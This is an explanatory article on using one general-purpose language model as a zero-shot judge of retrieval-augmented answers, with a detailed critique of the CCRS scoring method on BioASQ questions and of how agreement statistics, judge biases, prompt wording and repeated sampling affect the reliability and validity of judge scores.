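# Using one general-purpose language model as a zero-shot judge of retrieval-augmented answers: validity, biases and limits

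## What a judge model does and how its grades are checked

Retrieval-augmented generation answers questions by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from the results. Meta AI introduced the method in 2020 as a remedy for language models that invent facts or rely on stale knowledge, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025). The system's owner can keep it current by changing the documents, without retraining the model.

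These systems still make mistakes. The search can miss the useful passage or return a false one, and the model can misread a good passage or add material of its own. Developers therefore grade large batches of answers each time they change a component. Human graders are slow and expensive, so since 2023 many developers have used a second language model, the judge, to grade the answers. The developer gives the judge a prompt containing the answer, a written instruction and anything else the grading requires, and the judge returns a grade. Whether that grade can be trusted depends on what it is supposed to measure and how errors in it could be detected.

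### One question and five qualities

BioASQ, a collection of biomedical questions with expert-curated answers, includes a request to list the molecules that interact with EGFR, a cell-surface receptor. The reference answer names seven: EGF, betacellulin, epiregulin, HB-EGF, TGF-alpha, amphiregulin and epigen.

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps a typical system would use to handle this question. Before any question arrives, software cuts the documents into short chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. It converts the question in the same way, and the retriever picks the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. The system puts these chunks, called the context, into the model's prompt beside the question, and the model writes the answer. Suppose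 the context is a single passage that lists EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin, and the answer is "EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin bind to EGFR."

In *CCRS*, Muhamed (2025) has a judge score retrieval-augmented answers on five qualities, whose names differ slightly from those used below. Other papers call groundedness "faithfulness" or "support".

| Quality | What the grade should tell | Inputs besides the answer | Reference answer needed? |
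|---|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | Whether the context supports what the answer says | Context | No |
| Relevance | Whether the answer addresses the question | Question | No |
| Density | How much useful information the answer gives for its length | Question and context | No |
| Correctness | Whether what the answer says is true | Reference answer (Muhamed adds the context) | Yes |
| Recall | What share of the essential information the answer contains | Reference answer (Muhamed adds the context) | Yes |

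The sample answer is grounded, relevant, compact and correct, but its recall is only three out of seven.

Small changes to the example show that groundedness and truth can differ. If the passage wrongly lists nerve growth factor, which binds to other receptors, and the model repeats the mistake, the answer is fully grounded but false. A judge that checks the answer only against the context should still give it top marks. If the model instead adds epigen from its training, although no passage mentions it, the answer gains a true statement but becomes less grounded. A hospital that wants to trace every statement to a document would object to the addition, but a student who wants the list might not.

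An answer that includes all seven names in a page of background has perfect recall but low density. A paragraph on EGFR's role in lung cancer can be true and grounded and still not answer the question. A single overall score would not distinguish these cases, although they need different fixes. For example, a false passage comes from the document collection, while an unsupported addition comes from the model that writes the answers.

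A judge can grade groundedness, relevance and density on live questions from users, because these measures require only material that the system already holds. Correctness and recall require a reference answer that someone has written or approved. Without one, a judge grading correctness has to rely on what it learned in training, so its grade shows little more than whether two models agree.

### From word overlap to prompted judges

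Older automatic metrics compare words. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's short word sequences also occur in a reference text. ROUGE comes from summarisation, and a common variant finds the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts. These scores take little computation and are exactly repeatable, but they treat "epigen does not bind to EGFR" as a close match for "epigen does bind to EGFR" and penalise correct paraphrases.

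BERTScore, a later metric, compares numerical representations of the words instead of the words themselves, which helps with paraphrase. But as Muhamed points out, all these metrics compare the answer with a reference text, so none can directly measure whether the retrieved context supports the answer.

A language model can read the answer and the context together and grade the answer on a quality described in ordinary words. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), the first studies of model judges justified their use by having a model grade text that humans had already graded and reporting that the two sets of scores correlated. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviewed 63 papers on the evaluation of retrieval-augmented systems. Of the 41 that used a language model as judge, only six had compared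 the judge with human graders. All six found a positive correlation, which is encouraging but an easy standard to meet.

A zero-shot judge grades answers without graded examples in its prompt and without training for the grading task, unlike models that developers fine-tune as graders. Its prompt can still contain a long, detailed instruction, and a reference answer where the quality being graded requires one. A single-call judge is simpler still, because it grades a quality in one step, without first splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each.

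### Comparing a judge's grades with human grades

The most direct check is to have people grade the same answers and count the matches. This is item-level agreement, and the raw percentage can flatter a judge badly. Take 100 answers that a person and a judge have each marked good or bad:

| | Judge: good | Judge: bad |
|---|---|---|
| Human: good | 80 | 8 |
| Human: bad | 7 | 5 |

They agree on 85 answers. But most of the answers are good, and two raters who handed out "good" at these rates without reading anything would also agree most of the time. The human says "good" on 88% of the answers and the judge on 87%, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance the raters cover:

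kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The low value reflects a real weakness, since the judge caught only 5 of the 12 answers the human rejected. A program that always printed "good" would match the human on 88 answers, three more than the judge, but its kappa would be 0.

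The same 85% agreement can be much further above chance. In an example from *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix, 2025), two obstetricians sort 20 fetal heart traces into normal and abnormal. They also agree on 85% of the traces, but one calls 30% abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is only 52% and kappa is 0.69.

Kappa depends on the mix of good and bad cases, so comparing kappas across test sets with very different mixes is risky. Vanbelle and colleagues also describe a measure of agreement for each category, which divides the number of cases both raters put in that category by the average number each rater put there. For the 100 answers above, it gives 91% on "good" and 40% on "bad". The 40% matters most to a developer who wants the judge to catch bad answers. When grades run along a scale, a weighted version of kappa penalizes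 small disagreements less than large ones.

Many papers report a correlation instead. Pearson's correlation is 1 when the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human's, while Spearman's compares only the order. Neither requires the grades to match. If a person gives three answers 60, 70 and 80 and the judge gives them 40, 50 and 60, both correlations are perfect, yet with a pass mark of 60 the person passes all three and the judge passes only the third. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for German legal reasoning, reports the average size of the judge's deviations from the human grades and the kappa on pass or fail alongside its correlations.

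In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) built short science answers containing known selections of facts from a ten-item checklist, so that the right verdicts were certain, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark which facts were present. On the 180 answers with readable verdicts, the judge's totals correlated with the true totals at 0.921, but it marked 10.4% of the missing facts as present and only 0.1% of the present facts as missing. More answers would therefore reach a given pass mark on the judge's scores than on the true scores, and the correlation does not reveal this. In a larger trial, *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human grades, but only 27 also met a standard based on the kappa between human annotators.

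A developer choosing between systems instead wants to know whether the judge puts them in the right order. To measure this system-level agreement, evaluators average each system's scores over all the questions and compare the judge's ranking with the human one, usually by Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If people rank four systems A, B, C, D and the judge ranks them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

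Judges usually agree with humans more closely on the ranking of systems than on single questions. Random errors on single questions tend to cancel in an average, and a judge that is equally lenient towards every system doesn't change their order. The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation track at TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations, shows how wide the gap between the two kinds of agreement can be. In *The Great Nugget Recall*, Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) had language models list the nuggets, the small facts that a good answer to a question in the track should contain, and mark which of them each answer included. They then compared the resulting scores with those from human assessors.

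The rankings of whole systems agreed strongly. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), which gives the early results, reports a lower tau of 0.324 when every pairing of a question with a system counted separately, and an average of 0.518 when the systems were ranked on one question at a time. That judge worked nugget by nugget and dates from 2024, but averaging over many questions evens out random errors in any judge's grades. Pradeep and colleagues therefore offer their method as a substitute for manual scoring of systems, and say that diagnosing individual failures needs better agreement per question.

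Averaging over many questions does not remove an error that favours the same system on every question. If a judge overrates long answers, the system that writes the longest answers gains on each question, and adding more questions only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

### Validity, reliability and the human standard

These statistics draw on two older ideas from the social sciences, validity and reliability. A measurement is valid when it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable when repeating it gives the same result. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, systematic error reduces validity and random error reduces reliability. *LLJ Cards* (2026) applies the same thinking to judges, and treats scores as valid when people can meaningfully interpret them in relation to a precisely defined concept. A groundedness score of 80 therefore means little until someone has decided,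 for instance, whether a true statement missing from the context should count against the answer.

A judge can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that rewarded technical vocabulary when asked to grade groundedness could return the same scores on every run. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges for this problem in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. The researchers then edited the claims, making some changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a change of register, and others that should, such as deleting a hedge. Human annotators decided which edits were of which kind. The judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed it. The claims were not retrieval-augmented answers, but a groundedness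 judge should catch the same kind of error, such as an answer that says "binds" where its source says "may bind".

Some reliability statistics need no human grades. Zhu tested one that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the error-free ones. In simulation, with the judge's error rate fixed, Zhu could move it from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers varied in quality. The statistic therefore depends on the test set at least as much as on the judge. To learn about the judge itself, an evaluator has to vary the wording of the instruction and check whether the grades change, or compare the verdicts with trustworthy labels.

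Those labels nearly always come from people, who grade unevenly. Correlation with human grades is evidence of convergent validity, which means agreement with another measure of the same thing, but this evidence is only as good as the human grades. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that it is strong in text evaluation, where studies define their criteria loosely or differently. Their example is SummEval, a widely used collection of human-graded summaries. The original annotators scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies validated judges against those scores but defined fluency differently, used other scales such as 1 to 3 and 1 to 100, and had the judge grade summaries singly or in pairs.

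Human annotators can agree closely when they work carefully. In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa between humans was 0.801 across 1,994 items with three annotations each. Expertise alone does not guarantee such agreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), which used essays from the Thai bar exam, two of the three examiners reached a weighted kappa of only 0.38 with each other, while three language models averaged 0.71 among themselves on the same 15 answers. Much of the gap came from three disputed answers to one question. Without them, a related measure of agreement was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Fifteen answers is a very small sample, and models trained on similar text may agree because they share the same mistakes.

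Any figure for a judge's agreement with humans should therefore be reported alongside how much humans disagree with each other. *BenGER* measures the reliability of a single human reviewer and of the average of several reviewers, and treats these as a ceiling for the judge's agreement. A kappa of 0.6 between judge and human is close to the best one could expect on a task where two people reach 0.65, but well short of it where they reach 0.8.

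## CCRS: five quality scores from one prompted model

CCRS, short for Contextual Coherence and Relevance Score, applies the zero-shot, single-call approach to all five qualities. Muhamed, at Carnegie Mellon University, presented it at a workshop in 2025. Most earlier tools either worked in several steps or used smaller models trained as graders. Muhamed hypothesized that a strong general model could grade answers without the extra steps or the training. The scores were meant to approximate user satisfaction, but no users took part in the test.

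### The prompts and formulas

CCRS sends the judge five separate prompts for every answer. Each contains the texts to compare, a short description of the quality to score, an explanation of what 0 and 100 mean on the 0 to 100 scale, and an instruction to print only the score. An empty answer gets 0.

| CCRS score | Quality | Texts besides the answer | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
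| Contextual coherence | Groundedness | Context | Completely incoherent or contradictory | Perfectly coherent and consistent |
| Question relevance | Relevance | Question | Completely irrelevant | Directly answers the question |
| Information density | Density | Question, context | Too wordy, or uninformative | As concise and informative as the question needs |
| Answer correctness | Correctness | Context, reference answer | Completely incorrect, or significant factual errors | Same meaning as the reference answer |
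| Information recall | Recall | Context, reference answer | None of the essential information | All of the essential information |

For four of the scores, CCRS simply divides the judge's number, J, by 100. Correctness also includes a strict comparison of the two texts:

correctness = 0.7 × EM + 0.3 × J / 100

EM stands for exact match. It is 1 if the answer is identical to the reference answer and 0 otherwise.

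The coherence prompt asks whether the answer follows from the context without contradicting it, but the descriptions of the lowest and highest scores mention only coherence and contradiction. A judge that goes by those descriptions could still give 100 to the answer in the earlier example, because the unsupported addition of epigen contradicts nothing.

On the density scale, 0 stands for two opposite faults, so a developer who sees a score of 40 can't tell whether to make the answers shorter or fuller.

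The correctness prompt reserves 100 for answers that mean the same as the reference. "EGF, TGF-alpha and amphiregulin bind to EGFR" is true, but it doesn't mean the same as a reference that lists seven molecules. A judge that applied the scale literally would mark the answer down for what it leaves out, which is what the recall score is meant to measure. The judge also receives the same texts for both scores.

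The exact-match component adds its 0.7 only if a system reproduces the reference answer character for character. The BioASQ reference answer for this question is a full sentence that begins "The 7 known EGFR ligands are" and gives most of the names with their abbreviations in brackets. A perfect answer in any other words gets at most 0.3. Muhamed defends the weight on the grounds that biomedical work demands precision, but exact match rewards identical wording, and a precise answer can be worded in many ways.

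### Six systems and 4,719 questions

Muhamed tried CCRS on 4,719 BioASQ questions and six retrieval-augmented systems. Each system paired a retriever with a small language model that wrote the answers. The retriever was either BM25, which ranks chunks by the words they share with the question, or E5-Mistral, which compares vectors. The language model was Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B or Llama-3.2-3B. For each question, the retriever supplied 20 chunks of 300 tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, gave each of the 28,314 answers five grades, about 142,000 in total.

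The judge and the writers all date from 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The numbers below are therefore history, although the problems with the prompts and the formula do not depend on the model. These are the mean scores out of 100:

| Writer and retriever | Coherence | Relevance | Density | Correctness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, BM25 | 88.0 | 92.8 | 86.8 | 21.1 | 55.0 |
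| Mistral-7B, E5 | 88.6 | 95.4 | 86.9 | 21.8 | 58.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, BM25 | 67.9 | 87.1 | 79.1 | 18.5 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, E5 | 69.3 | 90.6 | 80.4 | 19.2 | 45.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BM25 | 68.9 | 88.3 | 80.2 | 18.4 | 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, E5 | 70.9 | 90.8 | 80.4 | 18.8 | 44.8 |

Mistral scored highest on every measure with either retriever. It led by 17 to 21 points on coherence and 10 to 16 on recall. Since the judge was a Llama model, any preference for its own family would have reduced Mistral's lead. Switching from BM25 to E5 raised relevance and recall by 2.4 to 3.5 points for the answer-generating Llama models.

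### An apparent slip in the correctness scale

Every system scored near 20 out of 100 for correctness, which looks alarmingly low. Muhamed attributes this partly to the weight on exact matches and partly to the difficulty of getting biomedical facts right. The highest correctness score suggests another cause, because it was 30.7 for each of the six systems and the published formula cannot produce that number. On a scale of 0 to 100, the formula gives at most 30 to an answer that differs from the reference in any way and at least 70 to an identical answer.

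But 30.7 is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 1, which is the score an identical answer with full marks from the judge would get if the software did not divide the judge's number by 100. The exact match would then have added 0.7 of a point instead of 70 points. Muhamed's published code for the statistical tests fits this explanation, because it divides the stored scores by 100 only when it loads them. This is an inference from the published numbers, and the paper mentions no such error.

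If the inference is right, the exact match contributed little to the correctness scores, and dividing a score by 0.3 roughly recovers the judge's own grade. The error is at most 2.3 points, and far less if identical answers were rare. Mistral's score of 21.1 with BM25 becomes about 70, and its score with E5 becomes about 73. The four Llama systems score between 61 and 64. The median score, 24 in every system, becomes 80.

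This affects Muhamed's conclusion that producing relevant text is much easier for these models than getting the facts right. On the published scale, relevance scores about 70 points higher than correctness. On the recovered scale, the gap is between 20 and 30 points, and part of it may come from omissions lowering the correctness score.

If there was a slip, it shrinks all the systems' scores alike, so it doesn't affect their order much but makes the differences look smaller than they were. The move from BM25 to E5 raised the correctness of Llama-3-8B by 0.70 points, which is about 2.3 points on the judge's own scale and close to the 2.4-point gain in recall. The paper's detailed results list this gain as significant (p < 0.0001), and only the gain for Llama-3.2-3B missed the threshold (p = 0.062). Yet Muhamed writes that better retrieval brought neither Llama model a significant gain in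 correctness, and suggests a bottleneck in how the models use what they are given.

Applying the formula as published would arguably make the score worse. Nearly every answer would score between 0 and 30, and the few that copied the reference would score above 70. A developer using CCRS would do better to drop the exact match and keep the judge's grade.

### Full marks and ties

Between 65% and 85% of each system's answers received full marks for relevance. This ceiling effect makes the score less useful because it can't rank the answers at the top. Muhamed takes it as a sign that the systems did well and that the score picks out the irrelevant answers. That may be so, but an overly lenient judge would also give this many perfect scores, and only human grades could show which explanation is right.

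Muhamed also calculated how often two randomly chosen answers from the same system get the same score. For relevance, the rate was 46% to 74%, and nearly all of those ties were between two perfect scores. Correctness and recall had fewer ties, at 15% to 18%, but that is still high for a scale with 101 steps. A judge that used only six scores, equally often, would produce ties 17% of the time.

| CCRS score | Answers with full marks | Ties | System pairs with a significant difference (of 15) |
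|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65–85% | 46–74% | 14 |
| Recall | 2–5% | 15–18% | 13 |
| Correctness | 0% | 16–17% | 12 |
| Coherence | 8–17% | 23–41% | 11 |
| Density | 3–4% | 21–33% | 11 |

Relevance has by far the most ties, yet it also separates the most systems, because the scores are averaged over thousands of questions. Mistral with E5 got full marks on 85% of its answers and Llama-3-8B with BM25 on 65%, a difference that is easy to detect over 4,719 questions. The relevance score can therefore help a developer compare two systems, but it is almost useless for choosing between two decent answers.

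### What discriminative power can and cannot show

Discriminative power is the share of system pairs with a significant difference. The term comes from research on search engines, where Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, treats it as a measure of a metric's reliability. It is 14/15 (0.93) for relevance and 11/15 (0.73) for coherence and density.

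Muhamed tested the pairs with the randomised Tukey HSD test, which Sakai recommends. For each question, the software shuffles the six scores among the systems. It then averages each system's shuffled scores over all the questions and records the gap between the highest and lowest average. It repeats this 10,000 times. The real difference between two systems counts as significant if fewer than 5% of the rounds produce a gap at least as large. The test is stricter than one that looks at a single pair at a time, because it compares each pair's difference with the largest shuffled gap among all six systems.

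So the differences are unlikely to be accidents of scoring on particular questions, but they are not necessarily differences in quality. The calculation uses only the judge's scores. Counting the letters in each answer would also give very high discriminative power if some systems wrote longer answers than others, but it would not measure relevance. *Offline Retrieval Evaluation Without Evaluation Metrics* (2022) proposes a method with high discriminative power but acknowledges that this is not enough to show that the method works. Sakai paired discriminative power with a second test of whether a metric agreed with a simple standard for the property it was meant to capture. CCRS has no second test against a trusted standard.

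The six systems were also fairly easy to tell apart. Eight of the 15 pairs compared a system that used Mistral to write answers with one that used Llama, and all five scores differed significantly in all eight. Any score that captured this contrast would therefore separate at least 0.53 of the pairs. In the seven pairs within a model family, relevance differed significantly in six, recall in five, correctness in four, and coherence and density in three each.

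Developers often need to compare systems that are much closer in quality. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) measured how much of the variation in judges' scores comes from real differences between systems. For ten current frontier models alone, that share fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of four question sets. The paper also estimated that the smallest gap several benchmarks could distinguish from noise was 0.41 to 1.24 points on a scale of 0 to 5, larger than the median reported improvement of 0.28. The CCRS test used far more questions than most benchmarks, which reduces noise but not any consistent bias in the judge.

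### Do five scores measure five things?

A set of scores needs convergent validity, meaning that measures of the same quality agree, and also discriminant validity, meaning that measures of different qualities do not agree too closely. If a thermometer and a barometer always moved together, we would suspect that both were measuring temperature.

Muhamed examined the correlations among the five scores, averaged over the six systems. Coherence correlated only weakly to moderately with the others, from 0.201 with correctness to 0.452 with recall, which suggests that it measures something distinct. Relevance and density correlated at 0.494. Correctness and recall had the highest correlation, at 0.756, and it reached 0.822 in the system that combined Mistral with BM25.

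Muhamed presents the 0.756 correlation between correctness and recall as evidence of convergent validity, because fuller answers are also more likely to contain the right facts. But CCRS defines the two as separate qualities, so a high correlation is a warning that the judge may not be distinguishing between them, which would mean poor discriminant validity.

There is precedent for that. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) analysed 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o on each of five criteria, looking statistically for a smaller number of underlying factors. Correctness, completeness and style all depended mainly on the same factor, although correctness was also strongly linked to a second one. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025), Feuer, Tseng and colleagues had four models compare chatbot answers on the same five criteria and found rank correlations above 0.93 between most of the criteria. Those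 models gave all their grades in one reply, whereas CCRS uses a separate prompt for each. Separate prompts are probably only a limited safeguard, because when Feuer and colleagues had the criteria graded one at a time, the scores changed a lot but the ranking of the chatbots stayed the same.

The correlation is not proof, however, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once, and human graders' scores overlap too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined how 12 model judges scored student essays. Before any adjustment, the correlations between different traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 for the judges and from 0.54 to 0.74 for trained human raters. Most of that came from real differences between the essays. To look for a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every grade, the study correlated what remained of each score after a statistical model had accounted for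 those differences. The judges' average correlation fell to 0.264. Some human raters' correlations were near zero, and others were about as high as the judges'. The CCRS figure of 0.756 is unadjusted, within the judges' unadjusted range and slightly above the human raters', so it is not enough evidence on its own.

The wording of the correctness prompt strengthens the suspicion, and so does a comparison with RAGChecker, a tool that splits answers into claims and checks each one. Muhamed ran it on the same answers. RAGChecker's precision is the share of the answer's claims that the reference supports, so it ignores omissions. Its recall is the share of the reference's claims that appear in the answer. If the CCRS correctness score measured correctness, one would expect it to correlate more strongly with precision than with recall, but the correlation was 0.366 with precision and 0.518 with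 recall. RAGChecker's recall even correlated very slightly more with CCRS correctness than with CCRS recall, where the correlation was 0.504.

The CCRS coherence score fares worse. RAGChecker's faithfulness measures groundedness directly, as the share of the answer's claims that the context supports, so it should have correlated most strongly with coherence. That correlation was only 0.304, while faithfulness correlated at 0.463 with relevance, which the judge scores without seeing the context. This is better read as evidence that the coherence score measures something looser than groundedness than as an overlap between the two tools, which is how Muhamed describes it.

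Around two thirds or more of the answers get full marks on each of faithfulness and relevance. A minority of bad answers, such as those that stray from both the question and the context, could therefore account for much of the correlation.

A more direct test would be to alter the answers. Chen and colleagues, whose edits to scientific claims came up earlier, point out that an edit can be harmless for one criterion and damaging for another. Removing EGF from the list of three molecules should lower only recall, from three sevenths to two sevenths. Adding nerve growth factor, which does not bind to EGFR, should lower only correctness. If the judge changed both scores each time, that would be strong evidence that it cannot separate the two qualities.

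### Where the two methods rank systems differently

The comparison with RAGChecker also gives a rough check on the system averages:

| Writer and retriever | CCRS recall | RAGChecker recall | CCRS coherence | RAGChecker faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, BM25 | 55.0 | 49.9 | 88.0 | 87.3 |
| Mistral-7B, E5 | 58.3 | 53.7 | 88.6 | 91.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, BM25 | 43.0 | 50.3 | 67.9 | 82.5 |
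| Llama-3-8B, E5 | 45.4 | 53.2 | 69.3 | 85.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BM25 | 42.0 | 48.0 | 68.9 | 81.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, E5 | 44.8 | 51.2 | 70.9 | 86.3 |

For groundedness, the two rankings differ only in the order of one pair of systems, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.87. Agreement on systems is therefore good even though the correlation on single answers is low, much as in the TREC results. However, the gaps between systems can differ in size. With BM25, Mistral leads Llama-3-8B by 20 points on CCRS but by only 5 on RAGChecker.

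CCRS and RAGChecker disagree on recall. CCRS puts Mistral ahead of Llama-3-8B by 12 points with BM25 and 13 with E5, while RAGChecker puts the two models level with either retriever. Tau between the two methods' full recall rankings is 0.6. One of the paper's main findings is that Mistral beats the Llama models on all five qualities, but for recall that result depends on which method does the grading.

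RAGChecker also makes mistakes when it extracts and checks claims, and Muhamed used Llama-3-70B for the extraction, where the RAGChecker paper used GPT-4o. Still, that paper compares the tool with human judgments, and nobody had done that for CCRS. When the two disagree by this much, a developer has no good reason to prefer the CCRS figure.

Muhamed instead compares the tools on discriminative power, and finds CCRS as good or better. CCRS's recall score separated 13 pairs of systems and RAGChecker's separated 12. For groundedness, CCRS coherence separated 11 pairs and RAGChecker faithfulness separated 12. RAGChecker's precision score separated only three pairs, which Muhamed counts against it. But the six systems' average precision scores all fell between 55.8 and 58.2, so the systems may really have been about equally precise, in which case a good measure should find few differences.

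The gain in speed is easier to accept. Computing all five CCRS scores took about a fifth of the time RAGChecker needed for its three, because CCRS skips claim extraction and the many comparisons that follow. This helps developers who regrade thousands of answers after each change. But CCRS returns only a number, so a developer who sees a score of 60 can't tell which claim failed, as they could with RAGChecker.

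### The missing human grades

Muhamed calls the lack of any comparison with human grades a significant limitation, and lists human studies, tests in other fields, and trials with other judges and prompts as future work. No replication or human validation of CCRS appears to have come out by December 2026, so it is unknown how well each of its five scores matches human judgment.

Developers still use similar prompts. *LiteRAG* (2026), which presents a retrieval system built on a graph of linked facts, uses a judge that grades correctness, completeness and relevance from 0 to 1 in a single reply. Its prompt separates correctness from completeness more clearly than CCRS does. Correctness covers accuracy, agreement with the reference and the absence of unsupported claims, while omissions count only under completeness. These clearer definitions remove one reason for the two grades to rise and fall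 together, but the judge may still not apply them, especially when it writes all three grades at once.

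## How wording, scale and repetition change a score

CCRS collects each grade once, with one wording and one scale. A second run, a reworded instruction or a shorter scale might have produced different grades.

### From a prompt to a number

A language model reads the prompt and computes a probability for every token that could come next. If the instruction demands a grade from 1 to 5, most of the probability normally falls on those five digits. Suppose a judge grades two answers separately and produces these probabilities:

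| | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most likely grade | Mean grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 4 | 4.32 |
| Answer B | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 4 | 3.68 |

At a temperature of 1, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, so answer A gets a 4 on about half of the runs and a 5 on most of the others. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks it. Both answers then get a 4, although the judge's probabilities clearly favour A, a difference that the mean grade preserves. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. Using the mean identified the better answer more accurately than using the top token in 92 of 120 comparisons. However, calculating the mean requires the token probabilities,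 which many providers don't release.

Judge models are also biased towards particular grades. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the answers, and a Mistral model tended to give a 4. On longer scales the bias is probably towards round numbers, which would explain why the recovered median for correctness in CCRS was exactly 80 for all six systems. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports an extreme case outside grading, in which Qwen3 produced only the number 42 when asked to draw numbers from 1 to 100 with equal probability.

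A judge model sometimes gives the same answer different grades, even at temperature 0. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the sum slightly. The order can depend on how many requests the provider's server is processing together. When two grades are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one the model gives.

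Yagubyan (2026) suggests in *The Coin Flip Judge?* that this probably caused the variation in one experiment, but did not test it. For each of 29 questions, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two good answers 50 times. At temperature 1, 13–14% of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. At temperature 0, with ten repeats, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

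The order of the answers may also cause flips. The protocol shuffled the two answers between runs, and if the temperature-0 runs kept the shuffling, a judge that always chose the first answer would flip about half the time. One question did have a flip rate of 50%.

### How often judges repeat their grades

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) is the study of repeated scoring that comes closest to groundedness grading. Three open models judged, yes or no, whether summaries of news articles were consistent with the articles. Each model judged every summary three times with the same prompt. Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was only 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B.

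Newer models seem to be more consistent when they repeat a judgment, though the evidence comes from other tasks. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), three versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed with their own scores at kappas of 0.886 to 0.969 at temperature 1. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), judge models from 2026 repeated 91% to 98% of their verdicts on pairs of answers.

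When a judge scores the same answers repeatedly, the average over many answers hardly changes. *ListQA* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B grade 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at temperature 0.7. Between 86% and 90% of the answers got the same score all five times, and the reported averages varied by at most 0.0017 on a scale of 0 to 1. With fewer answers, the noise matters more. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used GPT-4o mini to score 200 answers per task ten times on measures that included faithfulness and factual correctness. The 95% confidence intervals for the averages were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking.

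Single grades can still change sharply between repeats. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026), three repeats gave the same score in 68.6% of cases, but the largest gap was 25 points. Instability also tends to be concentrated in particular questions. In Yagubyan's experiment, 14 of the 29 questions had an average flip rate of 2.9%, and the other 15 averaged 23.6%. The experiment deliberately used answers of similar quality, so its overall flip rate is probably higher than a developer would see with an ordinary mix of answers.

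### What averaging repeated runs can fix

Suppose careful human graders give an answer 60 out of 100 for groundedness, and a judge grades it five times:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade | 74 | 66 | 70 | 77 | 63 | 70 |
| Constant bias | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 | +10 |
| Random error | +4 | −4 | 0 | +7 | −7 | 0 |

The random errors cancel exactly in this example because the numbers are invented. In general, the typical random error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so a spread of 6 points on one run becomes 2 points for the average of nine. The bias stays at 10 points however many runs are averaged.

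Combining scores from repeated runs can make a judge more reliable, but it does not necessarily correct bias. *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade 20 spacecraft mission plans five times each. It measured reliability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which here is roughly the share of score variation due to real differences between the plans. The ICC was 0.748 for a single run and 0.937 for the average of five. *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026) took the median of repeated runs on students' music analyses, but one prompt remained too severe and another too lenient.

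In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, reducing noise by taking a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy against human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Switching off sampling made the judge repeatable, but its accuracy was slightly lower than that of the average single run.

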